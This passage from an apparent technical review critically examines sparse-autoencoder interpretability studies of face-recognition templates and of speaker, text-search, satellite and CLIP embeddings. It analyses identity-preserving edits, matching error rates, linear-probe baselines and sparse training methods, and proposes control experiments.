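SCOUT changes the template much less for a similar gain, except for "East Asian", where its gain is also smaller. The researchers extend each curve to the highest gain that at least 10% of the edited cases reach, so these are not average results. SCOUT's gain of 0.92 for "bald" may describe only the tenth of cases that responded best.

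The comparison also treats a smaller change as better, which is not always true. When Rot and colleagues added hair to photographs of bald men, the new templates had an average similarity of 0.75 to the old ones. SCOUT's "bald" edit leaves a similarity of 0.91. Flaws in the edited photographs could explain part of this difference, but hair loss may also change a template in more ways than one dictionary vector can express. SCOUT's edited template would then be unlike any that the network would compute for the same person without hair. This matters for generating synthetic data, the next use that Todorov and colleagues have in mind. They could test the edit on pairs of real photographs of the same person with and without eyeglasses, by checking whether it brings the first template closer to the second.

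The similarities are also computed differently. StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter produce a picture, and the recognition network then computes a template from it. For SCOUT, the researchers compare the edited template directly with the original and never pass the decoded face back through the network. That extra step would show whether the network still matches the picture of a bald man to the same person.

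### Similarity set by geometry

Todorov and colleagues conclude that their edits preserve identity, partly because edited templates remain similar to the originals. But the size of the edit almost completely determines that similarity. If d is perpendicular to x, then x + a·d has length √(1 + a²), and its cosine with x is

cos(x′, x) = 1 / √(1 + a²)

In 512 dimensions, a direction unrelated to a template is almost always nearly perpendicular to it. The table compares the formula's values with the similarities published for individual example edits.

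| Strength a | Formula | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.15 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 0.20 | 0.981 | 0.980–0.981 |
| 0.30 | 0.958 | 0.957 |
| 0.40 | 0.928 | 0.925–0.930 |
| 0.60 | 0.857 | 0.860 |

The published values, which cover five concepts and four networks, are all within 0.004 of the formula. The similarity therefore gives almost no information about the latent. At a = 0.4, no direction could have reduced the similarity below √(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.917.

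The same argument applies when the edited template is compared with y, the template of a second photograph of the same person. If d is perpendicular to both x and y, the edit multiplies their score by 1/√(1 + a²), which is 0.93 at a = 0.4 and 0.71 at a = 1. A score of 0.6 would fall to 0.56 or 0.42. Both are well above 0.25, the threshold that Rot and colleagues give for AdaFace, so the two photographs would still match whether or not d represents a meaningful feature.

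The obvious control is to repeat the edits with random directions of the same length. Serna remarks that moving along an arbitrary direction gives a generic or meaningless picture unrelated to the original person, but he gives no measurements. If he is right even for small edits, the decoded pictures would differ between learned and random directions. By the argument above, the matching scores probably would not differ much.

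### Errors at the matching threshold

Todorov and colleagues also tested matching directly. On LFW, they set each network's threshold so that 1% of comparisons between different people were false matches. They then edited one template in each pair with a = 1, left the other unchanged, and repeated this for each of the 8,192 latents.

| Network | FNMR before | Average latent | Worst latent |
|---|---|---|---|
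| AdaFace, convolutional | 0.33% | 0.43% | 0.67% |
| AdaFace, transformer | 0.23% | 0.41% | 0.73% |
| CosFace, Swin | 0.20% | 0.41% | 0.67% |
| ArcFace | 0.27% | 0.42% | 0.63% |

Even the most disruptive latent raised the FNMR by no more than 0.50 percentage points, and the researchers describe matching as essentially unchanged. However, the average latent doubled the Swin transformer's FNMR, and the worst one tripled the AdaFace transformer's. The figures are consistent with a test on LFW's 3,000 standard same-person pairs, in which case the largest increase would be 15 missed matches.

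Testing every latent makes the result thorough, but the test is easy to pass. At a = 1, a perpendicular direction causes a false non-match only if the original score was less than 1.41 times the threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, only pairs that scored between 0.15 and 0.21 would be lost, and an easy dataset like LFW has few such pairs. A threshold of 0.3 would put pairs with scores up to 0.42 at risk. An FMR of one in 10,000, a hundred times lower than in this test, requires a higher threshold, and harder photographs would bring more genuine pairs close to it. Repeating the test on the IJB-C dataset at that FMR, with random directions alongside the latents, would show how much of the error comes from the features and how much from the size of the edit.

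The researchers do not report a false match rate after editing, although an edit that keeps a person recognisable could also make that person resemble someone else. Suppose a bald stranger's template has a score of 0.05 with the unedited template x and, because the stranger is bald, a cosine of 0.4 with the "bald" direction. If that direction is perpendicular to x, the edit at a = 1 raises the stranger's score to (0.05 + 0.4)/√2 ≈ 0.32, which is enough for a match at AdaFace's threshold of 0.25.

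Editing both templates is riskier still. If the direction is perpendicular to both originals and their score is s, the new score is

x′ · y′ = (s + a²) / (1 + a²)

Adding the same feature to the templates of two strangers with a score of 0 would raise their score to 0.26 at a = 0.6 and 0.5 at a = 1. Adding it to a whole set of templates, for example to create training data, could therefore make different people match.

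Real faces whose templates point in similar directions produce many false matches. Serna collected groups of photographs of such faces, such as young Indian women or Indian men in turbans. He used a threshold at which one in 1,000 comparisons between different people across the whole dataset is a false match. Within four of these groups, ArcFace's false match rate was between 5% and 32%. Adding a single feature to a template may have a smaller effect, because people in these groups resemble each other in more than one way. Comparing each edited template with those of strangers who already have the added property would measure this effect.

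## Voice, traffic, text and satellite embeddings

The SAE studies of face templates come from overlapping teams. Similar results with other embeddings would make their findings more credible if those embeddings resemble face templates in the relevant ways.

Several other systems turn each input into one vector and measure how similar the vectors are. Speaker-recognition networks do this with voices. One of them, TitaNet, turns an utterance of any length into 192 numbers, and researchers have decomposed its embeddings with an SAE. Re-identification networks for traffic cameras match pictures of the same car or pedestrian taken by different cameras. Text-search models compare the embedding of a query with those of millions of passages.

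Face, speaker and re-identification networks are trained to tell individuals apart, which does little to reward keeping information that changes from one image or recording to the next, such as a smile or background music. A text-search model has to keep the subject of a passage, which is also what people can most easily name. Finding readable latents in text embeddings therefore supports the face results less than finding them in speaker embeddings would.

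### Voices as a sum of 35 parts

Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026) argue in *LISE* that SAEs are unsuitable for speaker embeddings. They reason that language has thousands of separate units, while earlier studies found that people commonly use only a few dozen terms to describe voices. They also note that a voice can lie anywhere between "dark" and "bright". They did not test an SAE, so they have not shown that it would fail.

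The argument is partly convincing. An SAE latent can be active at any strength, so it can represent degrees of a property. But only a few latents can be active at once, and properties such as pitch and face width are present in every voice or face. A sparse latent is better suited to one extreme, such as very deep voices. Many of the readable latents in FaceMINT fit this pattern, representing accessories or extremes such as infancy and baldness.

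The LISE method approximates a speaker embedding e as

e ≈ c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c₃₅w₃₅

where the weights cannot be negative and training pushes the directions to be nearly perpendicular. Wu and colleagues fitted it to 5,994 vectors, each the average of one speaker's recordings. Averaging a person's face templates in the same way would blur out smiles and sunglasses, so it would not suit an investigator who wants to explain one particular comparison.

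They also measured matching errors on the reconstructed embeddings, which the face studies did not. The table shows the equal error rate for two speaker networks. This is the error rate at the threshold where the FMR and FNMR are the same.

| Embedding | x-vector | ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|
| original | 2.30% | 1.80% |
| LISE | 3.08% | 2.10% |
| PCA | 3.02% | 3.28% |
| binary code with 512 units | 3.34% | 2.50% |
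| method trained with gender and nationality labels | 6.70% | – |

LISE raises errors by a third for x-vector and by a sixth for ECAPA-TDNN, though Wu and colleagues call the loss in performance negligible. These errors also occur at a false match rate (FMR) of 2–3%, more than 200 times the one in 10,000 that face-recognition operators often use.

The PCA results show why reconstruction error cannot replace this test. On its training data, PCA has the smallest squared error of any linear reconstruction with the same number of components. If PCA used 35 components here, as in the listening test below, LISE cannot have reconstructed the ECAPA-TDNN training embeddings more accurately than PCA did. Yet LISE had far fewer matching errors than PCA.

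In the listening test, 25 people heard three speakers with the highest weights on a component and three with the lowest, then assigned two or three new speakers to one of these groups. They were right 83.9% of the time for LISE, 59.1% for PCA and 49.0% for the binary code, where chance was 50%.

This test is stricter than asking people to describe a grid of faces, because each answer is right or wrong and concerns speakers the listeners have not yet heard. But listeners could answer correctly by hearing a different property from the one they named. For four of the five components with the highest accuracy, the published description mentions the speaker's sex, as in "slower-paced female" and "male, creaky voice". If one group were all women and the other all men, listeners could tell them apart without noticing the pace or the creak. Choosing speakers of the same sex for both groups would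 prevent this.

The last row of the table is relevant to privacy because an operator of traffic cameras might want to re-identify a pedestrian at the next crossing without storing the person's sex or skin colour. In the speaker test, organising the embedding around labelled attributes almost tripled the error rate. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier system that applied attribute classifiers to x-vector embeddings and raised the error rate from 2.3% to 17.0%. An SAE might allow a smaller change by suppressing only the latents for one sensitive attribute. Researchers would then have to measure the matching errors and train a new classifier on the edited embeddings to check whether other latents or the reconstruction error still reveal the attribute.

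Speech systems can also represent each short stretch of sound as its own vector. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explores steering age, gender and accent with a TopK SAE trained on these vectors. Its latents describe moments of speech, much as patch-token latents describe parts of a picture, so it is less relevant to face templates than an SAE trained on whole-speaker embeddings would be.

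### Search results from reconstructed embeddings

Text search provides the clearest example of the test face studies most need. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs on the search model SimLM's embeddings of 8.8 million passages and half a million queries. They then searched with the reconstructed embeddings and checked how well the correct passages ranked.

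The study used two main measures of search quality. Recall is the share of correct passages that appear in the first 1,000 results. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages a score across queries, where a query scores 1 if its first correct passage is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, with 0 if it is outside the top ten. The study also tested whether latents were readable by showing a language model nine passages that strongly activate a latent and one that does not, and asking it to pick out the one that does not. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

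| Active latents | Variance unexplained | MRR | Recall | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original embedding | – | 0.411 | 98.6% | – |
| 32 | 19.0% | 0.328 | 96.4% | 85.9% |
| 48 | 16.4% | 0.338 | 96.8% | 82.9% |
| 64 | 14.6% | 0.347 | 97.3% | 80.8% |
| 128 | 10.7% | 0.371 | 98.0% | 76.4% |

With 32 active latents, the correct passage is in the first 1,000 results almost as often as before, but the MRR falls by a fifth. The reconstruction keeps a query near the right passages but loses some of the order among the closest ones. The correlation between the old and new rankings largely misses this loss, since it is still about 0.93. Face recognition at a low FMR depends on similarly fine distinctions, because the threshold must separate a person from the most similar strangers.

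SCOUT's face SAEs also use about 32 active latents, but they lose 31–41% of a template's squared length. Measured as a share of variance, as in the table, the loss would be at least as large, because the variance of a set of vectors cannot exceed their average squared length. With losses this large, it is risky to assume that few face matches would fail, although the number of failures cannot be determined from these figures.

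To find out, researchers could reconstruct every template in a difficult test set such as IJB-C and repeat the comparisons. They should use both the original threshold and one reset to give the same false match rate, because reconstruction can shift all the scores. Suppose two strangers' templates each lose 40% of their squared length but keep everything they have in common. Once the system scales the reconstructions back to length 1, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.10 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17. Resetting the threshold would correct for a general shift and show how well the system can still tell people apart.

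*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses a less strict retrieval test. It retrieves medical images by comparing their most active latents, which it calls a "sparse fingerprint", and scores the results by their average similarity to the query image in the original embedding space. A face-recognition system could do well on that measure by returning lookalikes instead of the right person.

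### Matching by shared latents

Park and colleagues also tried searching without reconstructing the embeddings. They matched a query and a passage by the latents they share, much as older search engines match them by shared words:

score = the sum over shared latents i of f(qᵢ) · g(pᵢ) · log(N / (1 + nᵢ))

Here qᵢ and pᵢ are the latent's activations on the query and the passage, f and g limit the effect of very strong activations, N is the number of passages, and nᵢ is the number that activate the latent. Rarer latents therefore get more weight. With natural logarithms, a latent active on one passage in 10 gets a weight of about 2.3, and a latent active on one in 10,000 gets about 9.2.

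This method reached an MRR of 0.343 using the SAE with 32 active latents and storing at most 24 per passage, slightly better than the 0.328 from reconstructed embeddings. It also makes scores easier to explain, because every part of a score comes from a latent, with no reconstruction error. In face recognition, however, giving rare latents more weight could raise the score of two strangers who both wear a bindi, so its effect on the FMR would need testing.

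The method fell further behind SimLM on difficult queries. With the 128-latent SAE, its MRR was 90% of SimLM's over all 6,980 test queries (0.368 compared with 0.411), but only 77% on the 988 queries where a standard word-matching method failed to place the correct passage in the first 1,000 results (0.143 compared with 0.185). Park and colleagues describe the method as "on par" with SimLM on these difficult queries, which seems to overstate the result.

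According to *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026), SAEs have also outperformed other ways of compressing precomputed embeddings in recommender systems and image retrieval. This is evidence that SAEs are useful, but a compressed code can preserve rankings even if people can't interpret its latents.

Park and colleagues also tested readability with people. Annotators saw a query, two passages and descriptions of the active latents, and had to predict which passage SimLM would rank higher. In one version, SimLM's top 1,000 results left out the passage marked as correct but included the other one. Annotators predicted its ranking 92.1% of the time. Always picking the marked passage would have been wrong every time, which suggests that the descriptions helped them anticipate the model's mistakes. But each query had only one passage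 marked as correct, so some of these "mistakes" may have been good answers. Testing a second group without the descriptions would show how much the descriptions helped.

In a similar test for faces, people could see two pairs of photographs, with a list of active latents for each pair, and say which pair they think the system scored higher. This would test whether the latents explain the system's scores, whereas naming what a grid of faces has in common does not.

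### Editing a query and searching again

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* took the idea behind SCOUT's edits and applied it to text search. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on OpenAI embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts in astrophysics and machine learning. For 50 queries in each field, they set one active latent to zero, raised an inactive one, and searched again. A language model compared the ten papers found before and after the change, and tried to pick the changed latents from five options.

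When the edited query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, the model's accuracy was about 20% higher than when another language model had rewritten the query in words. The test used only latents whose labels predicted their activity very well, so it shows what the best latents can do. The researchers did not measure how well reconstructed embeddings rank papers, and listed testing this on a standard benchmark as future work.

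Face researchers could use this design to check an edit without a decoder. They could add the "eyeglasses" direction to a template, search a large collection of real photographs, and count how many of the closest faces wear glasses. Repeating the search with random directions would provide a baseline. Because the results are real photographs, a decoder could not have added the glasses. The search would also show whether the edit made the template match strangers.

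### A random dictionary for satellite data

Earth-observation models such as AlphaEarth and Tessera summarise a year of satellite data for each 10-metre square of land in a vector of 64 or 128 numbers. Researchers use these vectors to make maps, not to recognise individuals. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) includes a frozen-decoder control, an SAE with a random dictionary.

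Training the SAEs improved reconstruction. With 1,024 latents and 16 active per pixel, the trained SAEs left as little as 2.7% of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained, compared with 22% for the random dictionary and 30% for the first 16 principal components. On Tessera, the best figure was 8.4%, compared with 47% for the random dictionary.

The results on what the latents mean were less clear. Benson and colleagues used AUROC to compare each latent with 20 groups of map labels, such as water and cropland. AUROC is the probability that a random pixel from the group activates the latent more than a random pixel from outside it, with ties counting half. They counted a latent as matching a group if its AUROC was at least 0.65, or at most 0.35, which means the latent tends to be less active inside the group than outside it.

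Individual numbers in the AlphaEarth embedding matched a median of 12 groups, while 88% of the usable latents in a Matryoshka SAE matched at most one. The figure for a random dictionary was 89%, so the SAE's result is not strong evidence that its latents are monosemantic. The random dictionary also had more latents that matched at least one group, 234 compared with the SAE's 136.

Sparsity explains this. If a latent fires on a share p of water pixels and nowhere else, its AUROC is p + (1 − p)/2, so it has to fire on at least 30% of water pixels to reach 0.65. The average latent fires on only 1.6% of all pixels, and 80% of the Matryoshka latents matched no group. The same problem would arise if face researchers counted how many CelebA labels each latent matches, because a latent that almost never fires would seem very specific.

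Benson and colleagues also examined three latents for woody vegetation that seemed to divide it into tropical, dry and northern types. But random compact divisions of forest areas agreed with climate and biome maps about as well as the latents did, because nearby places tend to be similar. Repeated photographs of one person cause the same problem in face datasets. Face researchers could adapt this control by forming random groups of people, keeping each person's photographs together, and checking how often such groups appear to share a concept.

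A practical test used distance from the training data to predict where estimates of tree height would be wrong. SAE codes improved these predictions for both embeddings, but the random sparse code improved them just as much as the SAE codes on AlphaEarth and about a third as much on Tessera.

### Iris, fingerprint, gait and spoofing

Four searches of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no SAE studies of iris, fingerprint or gait recognition, or of face anti-spoofing, which detects photographs and masks presented to a camera in place of a real face. Such studies may have appeared elsewhere.

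The closest result is *The Deepfake Detective* (2025), which trains SAEs on the layers of a network that detects manipulated media. It treats a low share of active latents as a sign of "highly disentangled or focused features". That inference is weak, because the sparsity penalty in training makes most latents inactive whether or not they have a clear meaning. A better test would be to suppress a latent and see whether the detector's classification changes.

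## Comparisons with simpler methods and with sparsity built into training

A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on activations, finds a direction for a specified property from a modest number of labelled examples. Training an SAE takes far more data, and someone still has to work out what its latents mean. The most thorough tests of whether this extra effort is worthwhile have been in language models.

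### Probes against latents in language models

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks on text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each text, they took the activation vector at the last token from one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B. For the SAE method, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five ordinary classifiers trained on the activation vector itself, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

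With so many methods and SAEs being compared, some SAE would win on some task by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used validation data to choose the best method for each task, with and without SAEs among the options, and compared the results on test data. Including SAEs did not improve the results. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than without that option.

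The researchers expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, because using a few interpretable latents might keep a classifier from learning accidental patterns. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested on altered texts. SAEs did not improve average performance under any of these conditions. One latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English words.

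An earlier study by Bricken and others, which used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, had found a slight advantage for SAEs on a single dataset. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same approach, the SAE's share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they built a baseline that could also use the whole text. (These percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46 datasets, although the number of datasets given in the paper is 60.)

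One of their results is more encouraging for datasets like CelebA, whose labels are also imperfect. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a standard collection of sentences labelled for grammar. On those disputed sentences, a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text did considerably better than logistic regression. But the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have done worse on the other sentences. The researchers could also use logistic regression to find the suspicious labels.

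In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a narrower test, on recognising requests with harmful intent, including requests hidden behind jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 even on jailbreaks that were absent from training. Single SAE latents could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 could, but it generalised less well to the new prompts. Fine-tuning the SAE on conversations closed only about half of the gap with the linear probe.

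Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions had an AUROC about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for prompts like those in the training set, and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar prompts. An SAE can therefore discard information that is needed only for harder tests. Reconstructed face templates could likewise pass on LFW but fail on difficult photographs.

The comparison slightly favoured the probe, because the researchers had already used SAE latents to clean the data. One latent that separated the two classes well fired on question marks, which led them to notice that all the questions were in the harmless set. Without that correction, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks. The team still gave SAE research a lower priority because of these results and similar ones from other groups, but kept SAEs as one tool among several.

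### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they apply only to tasks such as detection and steering, where someone names a concept in advance and the SAE has to find or produce it. They argue that SAEs have done well when the task is to discover concepts that no one named in advance.

In one application of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers train an SAE on embeddings of news headlines, select the latents that predict how much readers engaged with the headlines, and have a language model describe those latents. Each description becomes a hypothesis about what attracts readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than using the raw embedding values, topic models or a prompted language model, and raters found them more helpful.

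A faulty latent also does less harm in this role. If a latent misses half of the headlines about protests, a protest detector built on it will fail. Researchers can still use it to notice that protests may matter, then label the headlines directly without relying on the latent.

The argument is sensible, but there is less evidence for it than against SAEs on known concepts. Rajiv Movva, one of the position paper's two lead authors, also led the headline study. The other main example, which traces how a language model plans a rhyme, uses a related method instead of a standard SAE. Both examples concern text, where a language model can name a latent fairly reliably. The FaceMINT survey showed that names for face latents can be less reliable.

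The two main face studies also differ in this way. FaceMINT searched for unknown concepts, while SCOUT acts on concepts named in advance, so probes are a direct alternative to SCOUT.

A face-recognition version of the headline study could start with pairs of photographs that the system wrongly matches as the same person. Researchers would look for latents that are active in both photographs more often than in both photographs of correctly rejected pairs. They would name the property that such a latent seems to represent and label a new set of photographs for it by hand. The false match rate among people who share that property would then be a finding even if the latent was unreliable. Researchers should repeat these steps with principal components to see whether the SAE suggests any properties that the components miss.

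Such a search would work best if the latents that fire most often were readable, but the usual average of readability scores can hide that they are not. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE has thousands of easily described latents for rare word pairs, while a small group of unreadable latents does all the remaining reconstruction. They recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it fires, which would give little weight to FaceMINT's sample of rarely active latents. Smith and colleagues also found that an extra penalty on firing frequency could remove most latents active on more than about 10% of tokens, with only slightly worse reconstruction. FaceMINT's examiners saw no pattern in most of the latents above that frequency, so the penalty would be worth trying on faces.

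### What simpler methods found in face templates

Researchers knew long before the first face SAE that templates contain more than identity. In *Beyond Identity* (2020), Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues trained a neural network to predict 113 attributes from FaceNet and ArcFace templates. The attributes are 40 labels from CelebA and 73 from LFW, so a few, such as baldness, are counted twice. No person appeared in both the training and test sets.

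An attribute counted as easily predictable if the network's balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight, was above 90% on all test faces. It counted as predictable if balanced accuracy passed 90% only on the half of the predictions in which the network was most confident. Thirty-nine attributes were easily predictable and another 35 were predictable. The easily predictable ones included age, hairstyle, hair colour, beards, make-up and glasses, many of which a recognition system is supposed to ignore.

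The LFW figures are probably a little optimistic, because an automatic classifier produced the labels and Terhörst and colleagues discarded 52% of them to keep only the clearer cases. They caution that a failed prediction does not prove an attribute is missing from the template. But for common accessories and hair, an SAE trained on such templates would be separating information that a classifier can already extract.

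A probe can read an attribute from a template almost perfectly even if the attribute rarely changes a match decision, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the attribute affects matching. Suppose glasses add 0.2 to a template of length 1 along some direction, and templates otherwise vary along that direction by about 0.044, which is typical if the variation is spread evenly over 512 dimensions. A cut-off at 0.1 would classify about 99% of faces correctly. But if two strangers both wore glasses, their similarity score would rise by only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

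Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, directly measured distances between the face templates of 1,965 people from CelebA in five recognition networks. For each of the 40 attribute labels, they compared distances between people who share the attribute with those between people who differ in it, using at most one photograph per person in each group. The two sets of distances differed for a large majority of the attributes. Men's and women's templates formed clearly separate regions, although the training objective did not require this.

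Attributes that stay constant across a person's photographs affected these distances more than attributes that vary. In the five networks, the rank correlation between an attribute's variability within a person and its effect on distances was between −0.57 and −0.66. This is consistent with the result of Terhörst and colleagues. A beard or a pair of glasses may be easy to read from a template and still affect the comparison of two people less than a stable trait does. Leroy and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on synthetic faces in which only one attribute varied, which made the templates less sensitive to that attribute. Such fine-tuning is an alternative to editing templates when the goal is to reduce the influence of glasses.

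Plesh and colleagues' "smile" direction can be viewed as a picture, and so can the directions in *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion* (2023). That paper found principal components hard to interpret and computed directions for chosen properties instead. Moving ArcFace templates along one of them turned the head somewhat in the decoded picture, and some networks also had a direction for emotion. Increasing age could also make glasses appear, a bias that came from the photographs used to train the decoder.

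### A fair contest for one attribute

Todorov and colleagues cite some of this work as a reason to expect semantic factors in face templates to be more stable than those in general image embeddings. They compared SCOUT with programs that edit photographs, though, and a direction computed from labelled templates would be a closer rival. For an attribute such as eyeglasses, a fair contest could run as follows:

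1. Divide the people, not just the photographs, into a training group and a test group.
2. Use the same training labels to compute a difference-of-means direction, train a linear probe and choose the best SAE latent. Include a random direction as a control.
3. Compare how well each detects eyeglasses on the test group.
4. Edit test templates along each direction, adjusting the strength a until all of them produce the same average change in the attribute.
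5. Compare the FMR and FNMR after these edits, at a threshold that originally gave one false match in 10,000.

Matching the effect is essential because, as SCOUT's edits showed, the strength of an edit largely determines how far the template moves, regardless of what the direction means. The direction that achieves the effect with the smallest edit strength a is therefore likely to win.

How researchers score the edits could decide the result. Suppose they measure eyeglasses with a linear classifier whose direction is w, with length 1. Before rescaling, an edit of strength a along d raises the classifier's reading by a(w · d), which is greatest when d equals w. A latent with a cosine of 0.6 to w would need a strength of 0.67 to match the effect of w at 0.4, and its similarity to the original would fall to 0.83 instead of 0.93, so the probe would win by construction. If CLIP selects the latent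 and also scores the edited faces, the SAE has the advantage. Having people count the glasses among each edited template's closest real photographs, as suggested earlier, would be more neutral.

The accuracy of a difference of means also depends on the number of labels. In the earlier example, glasses add 0.2 to a template that otherwise varies evenly in 512 dimensions. With ten photographs in each group, the difference of means would have an expected cosine of about 0.41 with the true direction, rising to 0.98 with 1,000 in each group. A latent with a cosine of 0.8 would be closer to the true direction than the ten-photograph estimate, provided that researchers could identify the right latent from so few labels, but not as close as the 1,000-photograph estimate.

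SCOUT needs no hand labelling because CLIP selects its positive and negative photographs. Subtracting the average template of the negative set from that of the positive set would give a direction to compare with the SAE. This comparison would take almost no extra work and would show directly what the SAE contributes. Bărbălau and colleagues ran a similar test with a linear classifier's direction, but on CLIP embeddings, where there is no identity match to preserve.

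### A version of CLIP with sparse embeddings

Researchers can train a network whose own features are sparse instead of decomposing a finished one. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse CLIP* by widening CLIP's final embedding from 768 numbers to 55,296 and applying a ReLU to it, so that no number could be negative. They kept CLIP's usual training objective, with no reconstruction loss and no separate decoder. Penalising the activations directly, or keeping only the largest, made the embedding sparse too early in training and reduced accuracy.

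The table shows average accuracy on two groups of six classification tests and how often the model ranked the right picture first for a caption. The last two rows show a smaller CLIP model and the embeddings it produces when an SAE reconstruction replaces the original activations.

| Model | Active features | General tests | Fine-grained tests | Right picture for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
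| large CLIP, ordinary | 100% | 75.1% | 80.4% | 45.5% |
| large CLIP, sparse | 0.66% | 75.6% | 81.0% | 43.7% |
| large CLIP, sparser | 0.47% | 75.1% | 79.9% | 41.8% |
| small CLIP, ordinary | 100% | 57.5% | 71.1% | – |
| small CLIP with SAE | 2.8% | 56.6% | 69.5% | – |

The SAE uses a smaller model than Sparse CLIP, so each should be compared only with its own baseline. The SAE lost 0.9 and 1.6 points, while Sparse CLIP gained 0.5 and 0.6. Sparse CLIP's gain on the general tests depends on one test set, ImageNet-A, where its accuracy rose by 4.1 points. On the other five, it was 0.2 points worse on average. Its image network also has 14% more parameters, and the researchers leave open whether the extra parameters or the sparsity explains the gains.

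Sparse CLIP did worse on captions, and the sparser version did worse still. Sparsity may also hurt face recognition, which likewise depends on ranking many similar candidates correctly. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues suggest that sparse features concentrate on the main subject of a picture, whereas the captions often mention several subjects.

Clarity, the score used to compare readability, is the average similarity between the images that activate a feature, measured with the original CLIP. On ImageNet, it was 0.485 for the dataset as a whole, 0.519 for an SAE from the Prisma toolkit and 0.559 for the sparser CLIP. But the SAE had 916 active latents per image, while the sparser CLIP had 344. Pach and colleagues found that similarity scores rise as fewer latents are active, so part of the difference may come from sparsity alone. A fairer comparison would use an SAE with about 344 active latents.

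A clearer advantage is that most Sparse CLIP features respond to both pictures and words. Researchers can name a feature by running a vocabulary of 98,619 words through the model and seeing which words activate it most. Saved copies of the model also show that features change during training. One responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to David Beckham. Features for attributes might likewise become features for individuals in a face-recognition network trained this way.

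If a face-recognition network trained with built-in sparsity kept its accuracy, it would solve the problem of reconstruction error in SAE explanations, because each comparison score would be exactly a sum over features active in both faces. But developers would have to train a new network, and its features would not explain the systems already in use.

### Sparse losses for face recognition

In *Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (Koutsianos, Mošner and colleagues, 2026), the sparsity is in the probabilities that the network assigns to the people in its training set. The work is therefore not a face-recognition counterpart to Sparse CLIP, though its title could suggest that.

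Ordinary training gives every identity a probability above zero. For three identities with scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, the usual formula gives probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while a sparse alternative called SparseMax gives 0.75, 0.25 and exactly 0. Koutsianos and colleagues use a milder version of SparseMax and add a margin like CosFace's. An identity with zero probability doesn't affect the training step unless it is the correct one. For an average photograph, only about 1,020 of more than two million identities had a nonzero probability.

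The method improved recognition on IJB-C. With the false match rate fixed at one in 100,000, its false non-match rate was 3.65%, compared with 4.18% for CosFace and 4.30% for ArcFace under the same training recipe. The researchers tried 13 settings of their own loss and list two for each of the others. The extra tuning may have helped their method slightly, but repeated runs of one setting varied very little.

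None of this makes a template easier to interpret. The sparse probabilities disappear with the identity layer after training, leaving an ordinary embedding, and the paper does not claim otherwise. Interpreting these templates with an SAE would be the same task as interpreting ArcFace's.

### Scores built from small parts of the face

Another way to make a comparison more transparent is to limit the input each part of the network can use. In an early example, *Towards Interpretable Face Recognition* (Yin, Tran and colleagues, 2018) used extra training losses to make a network's features respond to different parts of the face.

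Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) impose a stricter limit in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*. They cut a 112 × 112 pixel face into overlapping patches of 28 × 28 or 56 × 56 pixels. Their network, RRFNet, processes each patch separately and averages the patch vectors to get the template. Each vector depends only on the pixels in its own patch, unlike a vision transformer's patch tokens.

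If f₁, f₂, … are the patch vectors of one face, g₁, g₂, … those of the other, and F and G their averages over K patches, the score is

F · G / (‖F‖‖G‖) = Σ fᵢ · gⱼ / (K²‖F‖‖G‖)

where the sum runs over every pair of patches. The decomposition is exact, but it is less simple than a heat map suggests. With the smaller patches, K is 33, so the sum has 1,089 terms, and only 33 of them compare the same position in both faces. The rest compare, for example, an eye in one photograph with a chin in the other. A map limited to matching positions could therefore omit much of the score.

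Ozturk and colleagues report that RRFNet is competitive with leading methods when it uses the small patches and outperforms them in accuracy when it uses the larger ones. In a separate experiment, they trained a network for each patch position and found that one 56 × 56 patch from the centre of the face performed about as well as the whole picture. Combining such patches helped most with frontal photographs, while whole-face networks were better when the head was turned.

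RRFNet can locate evidence around the eyes but cannot show whether the eyebrows or the glasses were responsible. A latent from an SAE trained on finished templates may indicate glasses, but it has no location in the image. An SAE trained on RRFNet's patch vectors could in principle provide both the feature and its location, and the score would still be a sum over patches.

### Bias audits and European law

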